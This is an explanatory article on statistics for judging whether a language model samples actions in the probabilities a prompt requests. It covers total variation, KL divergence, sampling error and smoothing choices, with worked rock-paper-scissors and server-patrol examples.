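# Measuring how far a model's sampled actions depart from a target distribution: total variation, KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence, and sampling error

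## What is being compared when a model is asked to choose at random?

A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Users sometimes want to control that variation, so they list a few actions with a probability for each and ask the model to pick one. For example, a prompt might ask for rock with probability 0.1, paper with probability 0.2 and scissors with probability 0.7. Suppose a user sends this prompt 100 times and gets rock 4 times, paper 14 times and scissors 82 times. If the model followed the instruction, the counts should be near 10, 20 and 70. The questions are how far the observed counts are from these, and how much of the difference is due to the model and how much to chance.

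The target and the number of calls come from an experiment in *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025), but the counts are invented for illustration. Misaki and Akiba call the task probabilistic instruction following. The model must choose from a predefined set of options, each with its own probability, so that the frequencies of its answers match those probabilities when it is given the same prompt many times. Their other targets were a fair coin, a coin with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, an even choice among rock, paper and scissors, and a nine-way choice in which one option has probability 0.36 and the other eight have 0.08 each.

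### Where the probabilities come from

The most familiar target distributions come from game theory. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always makes the same move loses to anyone who notices. Yang and Zhang (2025) point out in *Failure to Mix* that the equilibrium gives each move the same probability. A strategy that assigns probabilities to moves in this way is called a mixed strategy, and the probabilities need not be equal. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave models a game in which one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match. If the matcher's prize for one particular match is raised to eight times the base prize, the matcher's own equilibrium probability stays at one half, but the opponent should choose the action that allows this match with probability one eighth.

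*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) describes a patrol agent that inspects one of four servers on each request. An attacker who has watched the agent strikes the server it inspects least. The attack's chance of success is one minus the probability that the agent inspects that server. This chance is lowest, at 75 percent, when the agent inspects all four servers with equal probability, and any other policy raises it.

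Other targets describe a population. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) tests whether a model can reproduce the proportions in which groups such as Democrats or Republicans gave each answer in opinion surveys. Still others are requirements of good design. A test-writer wants the correct answer to a multiple-choice question to fall on A, B, C and D equally often, because students will exploit any pattern. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) asks models to place correct answers this way. It also asks them for descriptions of people to feed to an image generator, with gender and ethnicity in the proportions of the United States census.

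Some prompts leave the target for the model to work out. Yang and Zhang told a model that a fragment of genetic sequence fit two genes equally well and that 1,000 earlier fragments had gone to gene A and 1,500 to gene B, then asked for an assignment that would preserve the true proportions. The right policy is to answer A 40 percent of the time, but the prompt doesn't include that number. A model can therefore fail by working out the wrong probabilities or by failing to act on the right ones. Foster separates these failures with a second task that has no opponent or prizes and gives the probabilities in the prompt. The rock-paper-scissors prompt also gives the probabilities, so a gap between its target and the model's choices is a failure to carry out the instruction, not a mistake in game theory.

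### Why a single reply has no score

Suppose the first of the 100 replies is "rock". Rock has the lowest probability of the three, but a model that followed the instruction perfectly would still produce it about one time in ten, so the reply isn't a mistake. "Scissors" is no more correct, even though it is the most probable action. If a marker gave a point for each "scissors", a model that answered scissors every time would score 100 out of 100, and one that followed the instruction perfectly would score only about 70. A single reply would be an error if its target probability were zero. Otherwise, as Yang and Zhang say of their own setting, no single response has an objectively correct answer, and one can only judge a collection of them.

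This makes the skill harder to train. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) uses a training method that draws a group of replies to one prompt, scores each reply, and subtracts the group's average score. In mathematics, the score records whether the answer is correct. If every reply instead gets the same score, based on the group's overall frequencies, the subtraction leaves zero for all of them and the model learns nothing. The paper therefore scores each reply by comparing the target probability of its action with that action's share among the other replies in the group. For example, "rock" earns a positive reward when the other replies contain too few rocks and a negative one when they contain too many.

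The task is easy to confuse with calibration in the usual sense, which concerns confidence. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which she gave a 70 percent chance of rain. The same check on a language model collects many questions with known answers and compares the model's confidence with how often it is correct. The rock, paper and scissors task repeats a single question that has no correct answer. The literature uses "calibration" for both. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean the match between output probabilities and a target distribution, and explicitly sets the other meaning aside. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a model "probabilistically" miscalibrated when its samples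 do not match a distribution specified in the prompt, and "semantically" miscalibrated when its confidence does not reflect correctness. An earlier workshop paper, *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* (Renda, Hopkins and Carbin, 2023), describes calibration as the nearest existing measure but insufficient for this purpose.

A model that can state the right probabilities may still fail to sample from them. It may correctly report that scissors should come up 70 percent of the time and then answer scissors on every call. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* that models often miss targets they can describe.

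### From replies to frequencies

The comparison involves three distributions. The target distribution, q, gives the probability with which the model is supposed to choose each action, here 0.1 for rock, 0.2 for paper and 0.7 for scissors. The model's action distribution, π, gives the probability with which it actually chooses each action under one fixed prompt and fixed settings. The empirical distribution, p̂, is the share of each action among the n sampled replies. Reading those replies lets us observe p̂ directly, but not π.

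| Action | Target q | Count in 100 replies | Empirical p̂ | p̂ − q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.10 | 4 | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| Paper | 0.20 | 14 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Scissors | 0.70 | 82 | 0.82 | +0.12 |

To compute p̂, the experimenter fixes the model, the prompt and the decoding settings, sends the prompt n times, maps each reply to an action, counts the replies for each action, and divides each count by n. Most of the difficulty is in the first three steps. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) sets out the steps in much the same order for language models in general.

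Decoding settings matter because they change π. Temperature, for example, sharpens or flattens the distribution from which the model draws each token, so measurements at two temperatures are measurements of two different distributions. Gu and colleagues found that samples moved closer to their targets at high temperatures but did not reach them. Experimenters cannot always control the decoding settings. Some commercial interfaces do not let users set the temperature, in which case Foster used the provider's default, and providers do not disclose every setting of their samplers.

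The exact wording of the prompt, including the order of the options, matters just as much. When Gu and colleagues asked for an even choice among left, right, up, down and fire, the model tended to prefer up. When up and down came first in the list, it tended to pick left and right. So π is specific to one prompt, and pooling replies from several versions of a prompt can be misleading. In Foster's experiments, Gemma 4 played the matcher in the version of the game where both actions should have probability one half, and it chose whichever action was listed first in all 1,440 replies. Half of the prompts listed one action first and half listed the other, so the pooled frequencies were exactly one half each, matching the equilibrium even though the model was not mixing at all.

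Each action should come from an independent call, meaning a separate request that shares no context with the others. Garcia-Lorite and Merino open a new client for every request so that nothing carries over. Asking for 100 choices in a single reply is a different experiment, because the earlier choices are in the model's context and can affect the later ones.

Then somebody, or more often a short program, has to read the replies. A model samples tokens, and an action is something that a reader extracts from them. "Scissors" and "I choose scissors" are different texts and the same action, while "move left" and "move right" are different actions that begin with the same word. Arabi and colleagues make this precise. If φ is the rule that assigns an action to each reply y, and P(y) is the probability that the model writes y, then

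π(x) = the sum of P(y) over all replies y with φ(y) = x.

The model's probability of scissors is thus the total probability of every reply that the rule reads as scissors, including any reasoning that precedes the choice. Misaki and Akiba made the reading easy by telling the model to put its final answer between fixed markers, from which a simple rule could pick it out. Where replies are less tidy, the rule becomes part of the measurement and needs checking like any other instrument. (Replies that no rule can read are a separate problem.)

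### Sampling error and model error

The table compares p̂ with q. The comparison one actually cares about is between π and q, and the two differ by an amount that depends on luck. For every action,

p̂ − q = (p̂ − π) + (π − q).

The first bracket is sampling error, which occurs because the frequencies in n draws rarely match the model's probabilities exactly. It shrinks as n grows. The second bracket is the model's own error, which more calls will not remove.

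If the model's true probabilities were (0.05, 0.15, 0.80), the excess of 0.12 on scissors would split into 0.02 of sampling error and 0.10 of model error. If π were instead equal to q, the model would be a perfect sampler, a source that draws independently and exactly from the target, and the whole 0.12 would be sampling error. The same counts are possible in both cases, though not equally likely. Sampling error can also hide model error. If the true probability of scissors were 0.75 and the sample contained 70 of them, the two errors would cancel and the frequency of scissors would match the target exactly.

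When the action is a single token and the model's internal probabilities are available, we can get π directly from them and measure the model's error without any sampling error. Arabi and colleagues did this for a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with a coin that was supposed to land heads with probability 0.005. The model gave heads a probability of 0.678, so the entire gap of 0.673 is model error.

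Zhao and colleagues divide the distance between whole distributions in the same way. They treat separate calls as independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Under this assumption, the expected error is a permanent mismatch plus a term that falls in proportion to 1/√n. The two errors can cancel on a single action, so the distances do not simply add. For any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, the distance from p̂ to q is at most the distance from p̂ to π plus the distance from π to q.

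How large is the sampling error likely to be? If the calls are independent and π stays the same throughout, the counts follow a multinomial distribution, which extends the binomial distribution of coin tosses to more than two outcomes. With k actions, the probability of the counts n₁, …, n_k is

n! / (n₁! × … × n_k!) × π₁^n₁ × … × π_k^n_k.

Under this model, the expected frequency of an action is π, where π now stands for the probability of that one action. The frequency's typical deviation from π, its standard error, is √(π(1−π)/n).

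For scissors, the standard error formula needs a value of π, which is unknown. Using the observed frequency of 0.82 gives √(0.82 × 0.18 / 100), or about 0.038. Using the target of 0.7 gives about 0.046, the standard error for a perfect sampler. The observed frequency is 0.12 above the target, or roughly 2.6 of these larger standard errors. Chance therefore seems a poor explanation for the scissors count, although a proper test would consider all three actions together. Even a perfect sampler would match the target counts of 10, 20 and 70 exactly in only about 1.3 percent of runs of 100, according to the multinomial formula.

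The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many replies. Foster collected 120 replies per decision problem from commercial models, to limit the cost, and 480 from models on local hardware. At a probability of one half, the usual 95 percent margin (about two standard errors either way) is nine percentage points with 120 replies and 4.5 with 480.

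Rare actions are even harder to measure because their standard errors, though smaller in absolute terms, are larger relative to their probabilities. For a perfect sampler and 100 calls, the standard error for rock is 0.03, which is 30 percent of its target probability, while the standard error for scissors is less than 7 percent of its target probability. One of Foster's prompts asks for an action with probability 0.01. There is about a 30 percent chance that a perfect sampler would not produce that action in 120 replies, so its absence would be weak evidence that the model never chooses it.

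The frequencies of the actions also depend on each other, because they must add up to one. Under the multinomial model, the sampling errors of any two actions i and j have covariance −πᵢπⱼ/n. This is negative, so a run with too many scissors tends to have too few rocks and papers. In the example, the gaps are −0.06, −0.06 and +0.12. Signed gaps sum to zero for any model and any target, so their sum can't measure the total departure.

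## What does total variation distance measure?

Total variation distance (TV) keeps the signed gaps from cancelling by dropping their signs. For two distributions p and q over the same actions,

TV(p, q) = ½ × the sum over all actions x of |p(x) − q(x)|.

The total variation distance between the observed frequencies and the target is ½ × (0.06 + 0.06 + 0.12) = 0.12. This is the distance for the 100 sampled replies, and the model's own distance may differ.

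The factor of one half corrects a double count. Both distributions sum to one, so the total excess on some actions equals the total shortfall on others. Here scissors has an excess of 0.12, and rock and paper have a combined shortfall of 0.12. The sum of absolute gaps includes both, so halving it gives the total excess. Gibbs and Su (2002) point out in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* that some authors define the distance as twice this value, so the same counts could appear in another paper as 0.24.

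TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no action in common. It is symmetric, so the order of the distributions doesn't matter. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models simulate human behaviour, gives these properties as reasons for using TV, and adds that TV stays finite when a model gives zero probability to an answer that people do give.

TV often cannot reach its upper limit of 1. It is largest when the model always chooses the action with the lowest target probability, and it then equals one minus that probability. In the example, a model that always answers rock has a TV of 0.9. The maximum for a fair coin is 0.5, so a TV of 0.4 is 80% of the maximum for the coin but less than half of the maximum for rock, paper and scissors.

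### Sets of actions and changed choices

TV is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of actions. In the example, the target probability of "rock or paper" is 0.30 and the observed frequency is 0.18, a difference of 0.12. For "rock or scissors" the figures are 0.80 and 0.86, a difference of 0.06. No set has a difference above 0.12, so TV is 0.12.

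This is because p's probability for any set of actions, minus q's, is the sum of the signed gaps of the actions in the set. Removing an action with a negative gap raises the sum, and so does adding one with a positive gap. The sum is therefore largest for the set of all actions that p produces more often than q, where it equals the total excess, which is TV. Swapping p and q gives the same result for differences in the other direction.

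Total variation distance (TV) limits what anyone can learn from one reply. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a single action comes from a source with the observed frequencies or from a perfect sampler, and an observer has to guess which. The best rule is to guess the first source after scissors and the perfect sampler after rock or paper. This rule is right with probability ½ × 0.82 + ½ × 0.30 = 0.56. In general, the best rule is right with probability ½ × (1 + TV), so with a TV of 0.12 the observer does six percentage points better than blind guessing.

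TV can also be read as the smallest share of choices that would have to change to match the target. Changing 12 of the 82 scissors to six rocks and six papers restores the target counts of 10, 20 and 70, and no smaller number of changes would do so. *RADIUS* (2026), a set of measures for comparing simulated with real survey answers, describes TV as the minimum percentage of probability that has to move. This doesn't mean that 12 particular replies were wrong, because changing any 12 of the scissors would restore the target counts.

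The formal version uses a coupling, which links two random choices while each keeps its own probabilities. Suppose one choice follows the target, the other follows the observed frequencies, and they are linked so that they match as often as possible. Both can be rock at most 4 percent of the time, because the observed frequency of rock is 4 percent. Similarly, both can be paper at most 14 percent of the time, and both can be scissors at most 70 percent of the time, which is the target probability. The two choices can therefore match at most 88 percent of the time and must differ at least 12 percent of the time.

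The two choosers can reach this figure. With probability 0.88 they make the same choice, drawn in the proportions 4 to 14 to 70. Otherwise the second chooser plays scissors and the first plays rock or paper with equal probability. *Mixing Times, Strong Stationary Times, and Coupling* (Valiant and Wootters, 2025) gives a smaller example with a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. Both coins can show heads half of the time and tails 40 percent of the time, so they need to differ only 10 percent of the time, and their TV is 0.1.

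### How much can a departure cost?

Suppose each action x has a payoff f(x), and the payoffs lie in a range of width R. The difference between the expected payoffs under p and q is the sum of (p(x) − q(x)) × f(x) over all actions. Subtracting the lowest payoff from every payoff leaves this sum unchanged, because the gaps add up to zero, and the payoffs now run from 0 to at most R. The actions with positive gaps then contribute at most R times the total excess, and those with negative gaps contribute nothing above zero. Exchanging p and q gives the same limit in the other direction, so

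|expected payoff under p − expected payoff under q| ≤ R × TV(p, q).

No tighter limit is possible without knowing the payoffs, because a payoff of 1 on the overproduced actions and 0 on the rest reaches it. Lin (2022), in *How Does Independence Help Generalization?*, states that TV is at most ε if and only if the expected values of every payoff function with values between 0 and 1 differ by at most ε between the two distributions.

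In the example, suppose a win counts as 1 and anything else as 0, so that R = 1. Against an opponent who always plays paper, only scissors wins, and the win rate rises from 0.70 under the target to 0.82 under the observed frequencies, a change equal to TV. Against an opponent who always plays scissors, only rock wins, and the win rate falls from 0.10 to 0.04, a change of half the bound. A departure from the target can raise or lower the win rate, and TV limits only the size of the change.

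The bound also holds against an opponent who adapts. The derivation held the payoffs fixed, but it applies to each of the opponent's possible responses separately, so even the best response can gain no more than R × TV from the departure.

The patrol experiment by Gu and colleagues is an example. They prompted three Gemini models to choose evenly among the four servers and called each model 1,024 times independently. An attacker who strikes the least inspected server would succeed 96.6 percent of the time against Gemini-3 Flash and 99.9 percent against both Gemini-3.1 Pro and Gemini-3.5 Flash, compared with 75 percent against a uniform choice. Gemini-3.1 Pro's choices were divided among the servers as follows.

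| Server | Target | Share of inspections | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.250 | 0.002 | −0.248 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.297 | +0.047 |
| C | 0.250 | 0.700 | +0.450 |
| D | 0.250 | 0.001 | −0.249 |

D's share is one inspection in 1,024 calls. Half the sum of the absolute differences is 0.497, so about half of the inspections would have to move to another server to make the choice uniform. A successful attack counts as 1 and a blocked one as 0, so R is 1 and the attacker can gain at most 0.497. The actual gain is 0.999 − 0.75 = 0.249.

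The bound holds, but the gain is only about half of TV, because the attacker strikes one server and profits only from that server's shortfall, while TV adds the shortfalls of A and D. With four servers, at most three can fall short of the target, so the gain always lies between a third of TV and all of it. If a model never inspects D and divides its inspections equally among the other three, TV and the attacker's gain are both 0.25. If it inspects C every time, TV rises to 0.75, but the gain stays at 0.25 because the attacker already succeeds every time in the first case. TV is therefore an upper limit on the attacker's gain, but a poor way to rank these two models by how exploitable they are.

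All of this assumes that the attacker knows the agent's probabilities but not its next move. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026), which studies defenders who randomly choose where to monitor a network, shows that randomizing can help only under this assumption. An attacker who saw which server the agent was about to inspect would attack a different one and succeed every time, no matter how close TV was to zero.

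### What a small distance can hide

TV does not measure whether a model randomizes at all. In the example, a model that always answers scissors has a TV of 0.30 from the target, while one that chooses evenly among the three actions has a TV of about 0.37. The model that never varies scores better because scissors makes up so much of the target. Anyone who needs unpredictability has to check for it separately.

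TV also changes little when an agent stops taking a rare action. Suppose an agent should send one case in 1,000 to a human reviewer but never does. The omission adds only 0.001 to TV. The payoff bound still holds, but R may be very large. If a missed review can cost 10,000 dollars, a TV of 0.001 still permits an expected loss of 10 dollars per case. Overusing a rare action, however, can produce a large TV. An agent that sent half of its cases to the reviewer would have a TV of about 0.5.

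Arabi and colleagues met a related difficulty when choosing a training signal. To reduce TV, it is enough to know whether each action is too frequent or too rare, not by how much. A reward based only on this would be +1 for an action that is too rare and −1 for one that is too frequent. Suppose an action's target probability is below 1/63, and its frequency is estimated from the other 63 replies in a group of 64. The action looks too rare if none of those replies contains it and too frequent if any does. The reward is the same whether the target is 0.001 or 0.01, so training cannot steer the model towards either. Arabi and colleagues therefore based their reward on the size of the difference.

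TV also depends on how the experimenter groups the actions. Merging two actions adds their gaps, and the absolute value of a sum is never more than the sum of the absolute values, so merging can lower TV but never raise it. If we merge rock and paper, TV stays at 0.12, because both gaps are negative. If we merge paper and scissors, their gaps of −0.06 and +0.12 combine to +0.06, and TV falls to 0.06. This lower figure limits the difference in expected payoff only when paper and scissors have the same payoff. In the patrol experiment, pairing A with C and B with D would reduce TV from 0.497 to 0.202 and hide the two neglected servers almost completely. An experimenter should choose the categories before seeing the counts, and keep actions with different consequences separate.

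Pooling prompts can cancel errors in a similar way. In Foster's experiment with Gemma 4, TV was 0.5 under each order of the options but zero for the pooled replies.

TV also ignores how similar the actions are to each other. For example, a survey question might have five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with a target probability of 0.2 for each. One model moves 0.1 of its probability from "strongly disagree" to "disagree", and another moves the same amount from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Both have a TV of 0.1, though the second error is worse. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), a comparison of models as simulators of public opinion, reports the Wasserstein distance alongside TV for this reason, and so does *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026).

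The Wasserstein distance is the smallest total of probability moved times distance moved that turns one distribution into the other. For ordered answers, it is the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' running totals of probability at each answer. The first model's distance is 0.1 because 0.1 of probability moved one place, and the second's is 0.4 because the same amount moved four places.

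*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) explains that TV is the special case of the Wasserstein distance in which all distinct options are equally far apart. The paper uses the Wasserstein distance for questions with ordered answers and TV for the rest. TV suits rock, paper and scissors and the four servers because neither set of options has a natural order. It may not suit a model that must choose a number or a price, since those options are ordered.

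Even where TV suits the task, it does not show which actions are too frequent or too rare. Action frequencies of 0.22, 0.20 and 0.58 are also 0.12 from the target, but this time the model plays rock too often and scissors too rarely, so a user correcting the prompt would have to shift the frequencies in the opposite direction. Similarly, an engineer repairing the patrol agent could not tell from the TV of 0.497 alone which servers it was neglecting. An easy fix is to report p̂(x) − q(x) for every action along with the TV, as the tables for both examples do.

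## What does KL divergence measure, and when does it become infinite?

Rock and paper both fall 0.06 short of their targets, so they count equally in TV. In proportion, though, rock did worse: it came up at 40 percent of its target rate, and paper at 70 percent. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares probabilities by their ratios. For two distributions p and r over the same actions,

KL(p‖r) = the sum over all actions x of p(x) × ln(p(x)/r(x)).

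KL(p‖q) is the average log ratio of the two probabilities, log(p/q), when the actions come from p. The average is weighted only by the first distribution, so the order matters. In the example, KL(p̂‖q) is 0.043 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and KL(q‖p̂) is 0.052.

Kullback and Leibler (1951) presented *On information and sufficiency* as a generalization of Claude Shannon's definition of information. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures* traces the divergence to the statistical problem of discrimination, which is deciding which of two populations a sample came from. KL(p̂‖q) is also easiest to interpret in terms of that problem.

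### Evidence against the target

The 100 replies could have come from the target or from a second source whose probabilities equal the observed frequencies. Each "scissors" is 0.82/0.70 = 1.17 times as probable under the second source, which adds ln 1.17 = 0.158 to the evidence for it. Each "paper" subtracts 0.357 and each "rock" subtracts 0.916. The total over 82 scissors, 14 papers and 4 rocks is 4.32, and the average per reply, 0.043, is KL(p̂‖q). Because e^4.32 ≈ 75, the replies are about 75 times as probable under the second source as under the target.

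The same steps work for any counts. Action x occurs n × p̂(x) times, so, as *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) shows, the probability of the replies under q is the product of q(x)^(n p̂(x)) over all actions. Putting p̂ in place of q gives their probability under the rival. The logarithm of the ratio is n × KL(p̂‖q), and twice that logarithm is the likelihood-ratio statistic G:

G = 2 × the sum of count × ln(count / expected count) = 2n × KL(p̂‖q).

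In the example, G is 200 × 0.0432, or about 8.6. Comparing G with a chi-squared distribution gives a p-value. The identity holds only for natural logarithms. In bits, the same divergence is 0.062, and multiplying that by 200 would give 12.5, which overstates the evidence.

*Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood* (2014) derives KL slightly differently. It takes the multinomial probability of the counts under q, averages its logarithm over the n observations and reverses the sign. The result equals KL only after the factorials are approximated, which requires large counts. For the 100 replies, this method gives 0.081, nearly twice the divergence. The ratio doesn't need the approximation because the factorials are the same under both explanations and cancel.

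The figure of 75 to 1 needs some caution, because the rival explanation, p̂, came from the data. No fixed distribution makes the replies more probable than p̂ does. Since ln t is never more than t − 1, the sum of p̂(x) × ln(r(x)/p̂(x)) is at most zero for any distribution r, so KL(p̂‖r) is never negative. Even a perfect sampler therefore gets a positive KL(p̂‖q) unless its counts match the target exactly.

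A second reason for caution is that KL does not obey the triangle inequality (*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, 2025), so it can exceed the sum of the sampling error and the model error. Suppose again that the model's true probabilities are (0.05, 0.15, 0.80). Then KL(p̂‖π) is 0.0017 and KL(π‖q) is 0.0290, which add up to 0.0307, less than the measured 0.0432. Subtracting an estimate of sampling error from a measured KL therefore does not generally give the model's own divergence.

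### The penalty for producing too little

KL(q‖p̂) is the average of ln(q/p̂) over actions drawn from the target q, where p̂ is the model's observed frequency of each action. For each "rock" drawn, this log ratio is ln(0.10/0.04) = 0.916, and it grows without limit as the model's frequency of rock approaches zero. Language model training uses the same kind of penalty. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) explains that the training loss on an observed word approaches infinity as the model's probability for it approaches zero, so a model learns to give some probability even to unlikely words.

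Either sum can have both positive and negative terms, which makes each term hard to interpret on its own. Mourtada (2025), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, replaces each term with p(x) × ln(p(x)/r(x)) − p(x) + r(x), which is never negative. The total stays the same because both distributions sum to one.

| Action | p̂ − q | Share of KL(p̂‖q) | Share of KL(q‖p̂) |
|---|---|---|---|
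| Rock | −0.06 | 0.023 | 0.032 |
| Paper | −0.06 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| Scissors | +0.12 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Total | 0 | 0.043 | 0.052 |

Rock accounts for more than half of the divergence in both directions, although its gap is only half as large as that of scissors. KL(q‖p̂) is larger than KL(p̂‖q) here because the model underplays rock, the rarest action. If the model overplayed rock instead, with frequencies of 0.22, 0.20 and 0.58, KL(p̂‖q) would be the larger, at 0.064 compared with 0.053 for KL(q‖p̂).

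The two directions differ most for a model that always answers scissors: KL(p̂‖q) is ln(1/0.7), or 0.357, while KL(q‖p̂) is infinite. In this example, KL(p̂‖q) can never exceed ln(1/0.1) = 2.30. It reaches that value for a model that always answers rock, and KL(q‖p̂) is again infinite.

Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters*, call a divergence "forward" when the reference distribution comes first and "reverse" when it comes second. With the target as the reference, KL(q‖p̂) is forward and KL(p̂‖q) is reverse. The forward direction rewards recall, which means covering everything in the reference. The reverse rewards precision, which means producing what the reference makes probable.

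The cross-entropy of p̂ relative to q is the average of −ln q(x) over the replies. KL(p̂‖q) is this average minus the entropy of p̂, which measures how spread out the replies are. Cross-entropy alone would be a bad standard for this task because it ranks the always-scissors model, which doesn't randomize at all, ahead of a perfect sampler. The always-scissors model has a cross-entropy of 0.357, while a perfect sampler averages 0.802. KL corrects this ranking by subtracting the entropy.

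The same reversal occurs in practice. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?*, tested text-generation methods against a known distribution of which token follows which. With 16 generation steps, the LLaDA method had a cross-entropy of 3.52 per token, which looks better than the 4.12 of exact sampling. But its KL divergence from the known distribution was 1.18, compared with 0.25 for exact sampling. The divergence for exact sampling was above zero only because the sample was finite.

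### Two ways to reach infinity

KL(q‖p̂) is infinite if even one action with a positive target probability is missing from the replies. That action's term, q(x) × ln(q(x)/0), is infinite, and no other term can offset it. In KL(p̂‖q), a missing action adds zero, because 0 × ln(0/q(x)) is zero by convention.

A perfect sampler can miss a rare action, which makes the measured divergence infinite even though the sampler has no error. If the target probability is 0.01, the chance of not seeing the action in 100 draws is 0.99^100, or 37 percent. The chance falls to 5 percent with 300 draws and to about 0.004 percent with 1,000. Missing at least one action is more likely when there are many rare ones. With 100 equally likely actions, at least one is almost certain to be missing after 100 draws, and the odds are still about even after 500. The chance never reaches zero, so the average of KL(q‖p̂)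 over repeated runs of a perfect sampler is infinite for every number of draws n.

Sometimes the infinite value does reflect a real failure. When Zhao and colleagues asked six models for descriptions of people in census proportions, four of them never produced the "Other" ethnic category in 1,000 calls, although its target was 3.4 percent. A perfect sampler would miss that category in about one of every 10^15 such runs. Because the value is infinite for all four models, it cannot rank them. KL(p̂‖q) is finite here and can be used instead. Calculated from the published percentages for ethnicity, it is 0.58 for GPT-4o, 0.29 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.23 for Llama-4-Scout and 0.19 for Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4o also left out the Hispanic category, whose target was 20 percent.

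KL(p̂‖q) becomes infinite if even one reply in a million falls outside the target's support (the set of actions with positive target probability). Suppose one of the 82 scissors replies had instead been unreadable, and the experimenter counted it as a fourth category. The counts would then be 4, 14, 81 and 1, and the fourth category would have a target probability of zero. TV would remain 0.12, but KL(p̂‖q) would rise from 0.043 to infinity.

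KL(target ‖ sample) can be infinite by chance, because even a perfect sampler may miss an action. KL(sample ‖ target) is infinite only if the sample contains an action with zero probability under the target, which a perfect sampler never produces. This is why Mourtada expects this direction to behave well when the sample really comes from the target. A single such action therefore proves that the source is not a perfect sampler, but not that it departs far from the target.

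### Repairs and what they do to the number

The usual repair for a missing action is to add a constant c to every count before computing the frequencies. With k actions, the smoothed frequency is

p̃(x) = (count of x + c) / (n + k × c).

Setting c = 1 gives the Laplace estimator and c = ½ the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator, as *Concentration Bounds for Discrete Distribution Estimation in KL Divergence* (2023) notes. Both have good theoretical support as ways to estimate an unknown distribution. For c = 1, *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) proves a bound that fits the present task, where the sample comes from the model and the comparison is with a different distribution:

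average of KL(q‖p̃) ≤ KL(q‖π) + ln((n + k)/(n + 1)).

With three actions and 100 replies, the last term is 0.02, so add-one smoothing inflates the divergence by at most 0.02 on average. But the bound does not limit underestimates, and smoothing can make a departure look far smaller than it is.

Suppose an agent should refer one case in 100 to a human reviewer but refers none of the first 100. The target q is (0.01, 0.99), and the counts are 0 and 100. The table gives KL(q‖p̂) under several common ways of handling the zero count.

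| Repair | Reported KL, in nats |
|---|---|
| None | infinite |
| Add 1 to each count | 0.000002 |
| Add 0.5 to each count | 0.0020 |
| Add 0.001 to each count | 0.059 |
| Replace the zero frequency with 10^−10 | 0.174 |
| Drop the empty cell | −0.010 |

The replies are the same in every row. Reducing the constant added to each cell from 0.5 to 0.001 multiplies the divergence by about 30, and each further tenfold cut adds 0.023, which is 0.01 × ln 10. Adding 1 produces an almost perfect score because it counts a referral that the agent never made, giving the missing action a frequency of 1/102, very close to its target of 1/100.

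Clipping, which replaces zeros with a small floor, has the same weakness as using a tiny constant, because the floor determines most of the result. Dropping the empty cell is worse, because it removes the only term that reflects the failure. This leaves 0.99 × ln 0.99, which is negative, and a KL divergence cannot be negative. If the experimenter also rescales the remaining target probabilities to sum to one, the result is exactly zero. In KL(p̂‖q), by contrast, dropping cells with a count of zero is correct because their terms are already zero.

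There is no theoretically neutral choice of constant. Mourtada shows that the smoothing with the best guarantee depends on how confident one wants to be that the error is small. The effect of a given constant also depends on the sample size. If the agent still refers nobody after 1,000 cases, the KL with 0.5 added to each cell rises from 0.0020 to 0.021, although the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. Two studies that use the same constant but different numbers of calls are therefore not directly comparable.

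Some papers add the constant to the frequencies instead of the counts. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues replace each probability p with (p + ε)/(1 + kε), where k is the number of possible tokens and ε is 0.000001. With a constant of 0.001, this method gives the agent a KL of 0.014, whereas adding 0.001 to each count gives 0.059. Even a tiny ε can matter when k is large. GPT-2, one of the models in the study, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so smoothing spreads about 5 percent of the total probability evenly over the vocabulary. Meister and colleagues found that their trends held for other values of ε, which gives some support to comparisons within one study but does not make individual values comparable between studies.

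A stray reply has zero probability under the target, so KL(p̂‖q) stays infinite even if the replies are smoothed. To make it finite, the experimenter has to give the stray category some target probability. In the example with one unreadable answer, a probability of 0.0001 gives a KL(p̂‖q) of 0.078, and 0.000001 gives 0.124. Tang and colleagues also smoothed their target, by mixing in a 0.0001 share of general token frequencies, but they treated the smoothed distribution as the true one and drew their exact samples from it. A user's prompt doesn't include a probability for unreadable answers, so any value added afterwards is the experimenter's choice.

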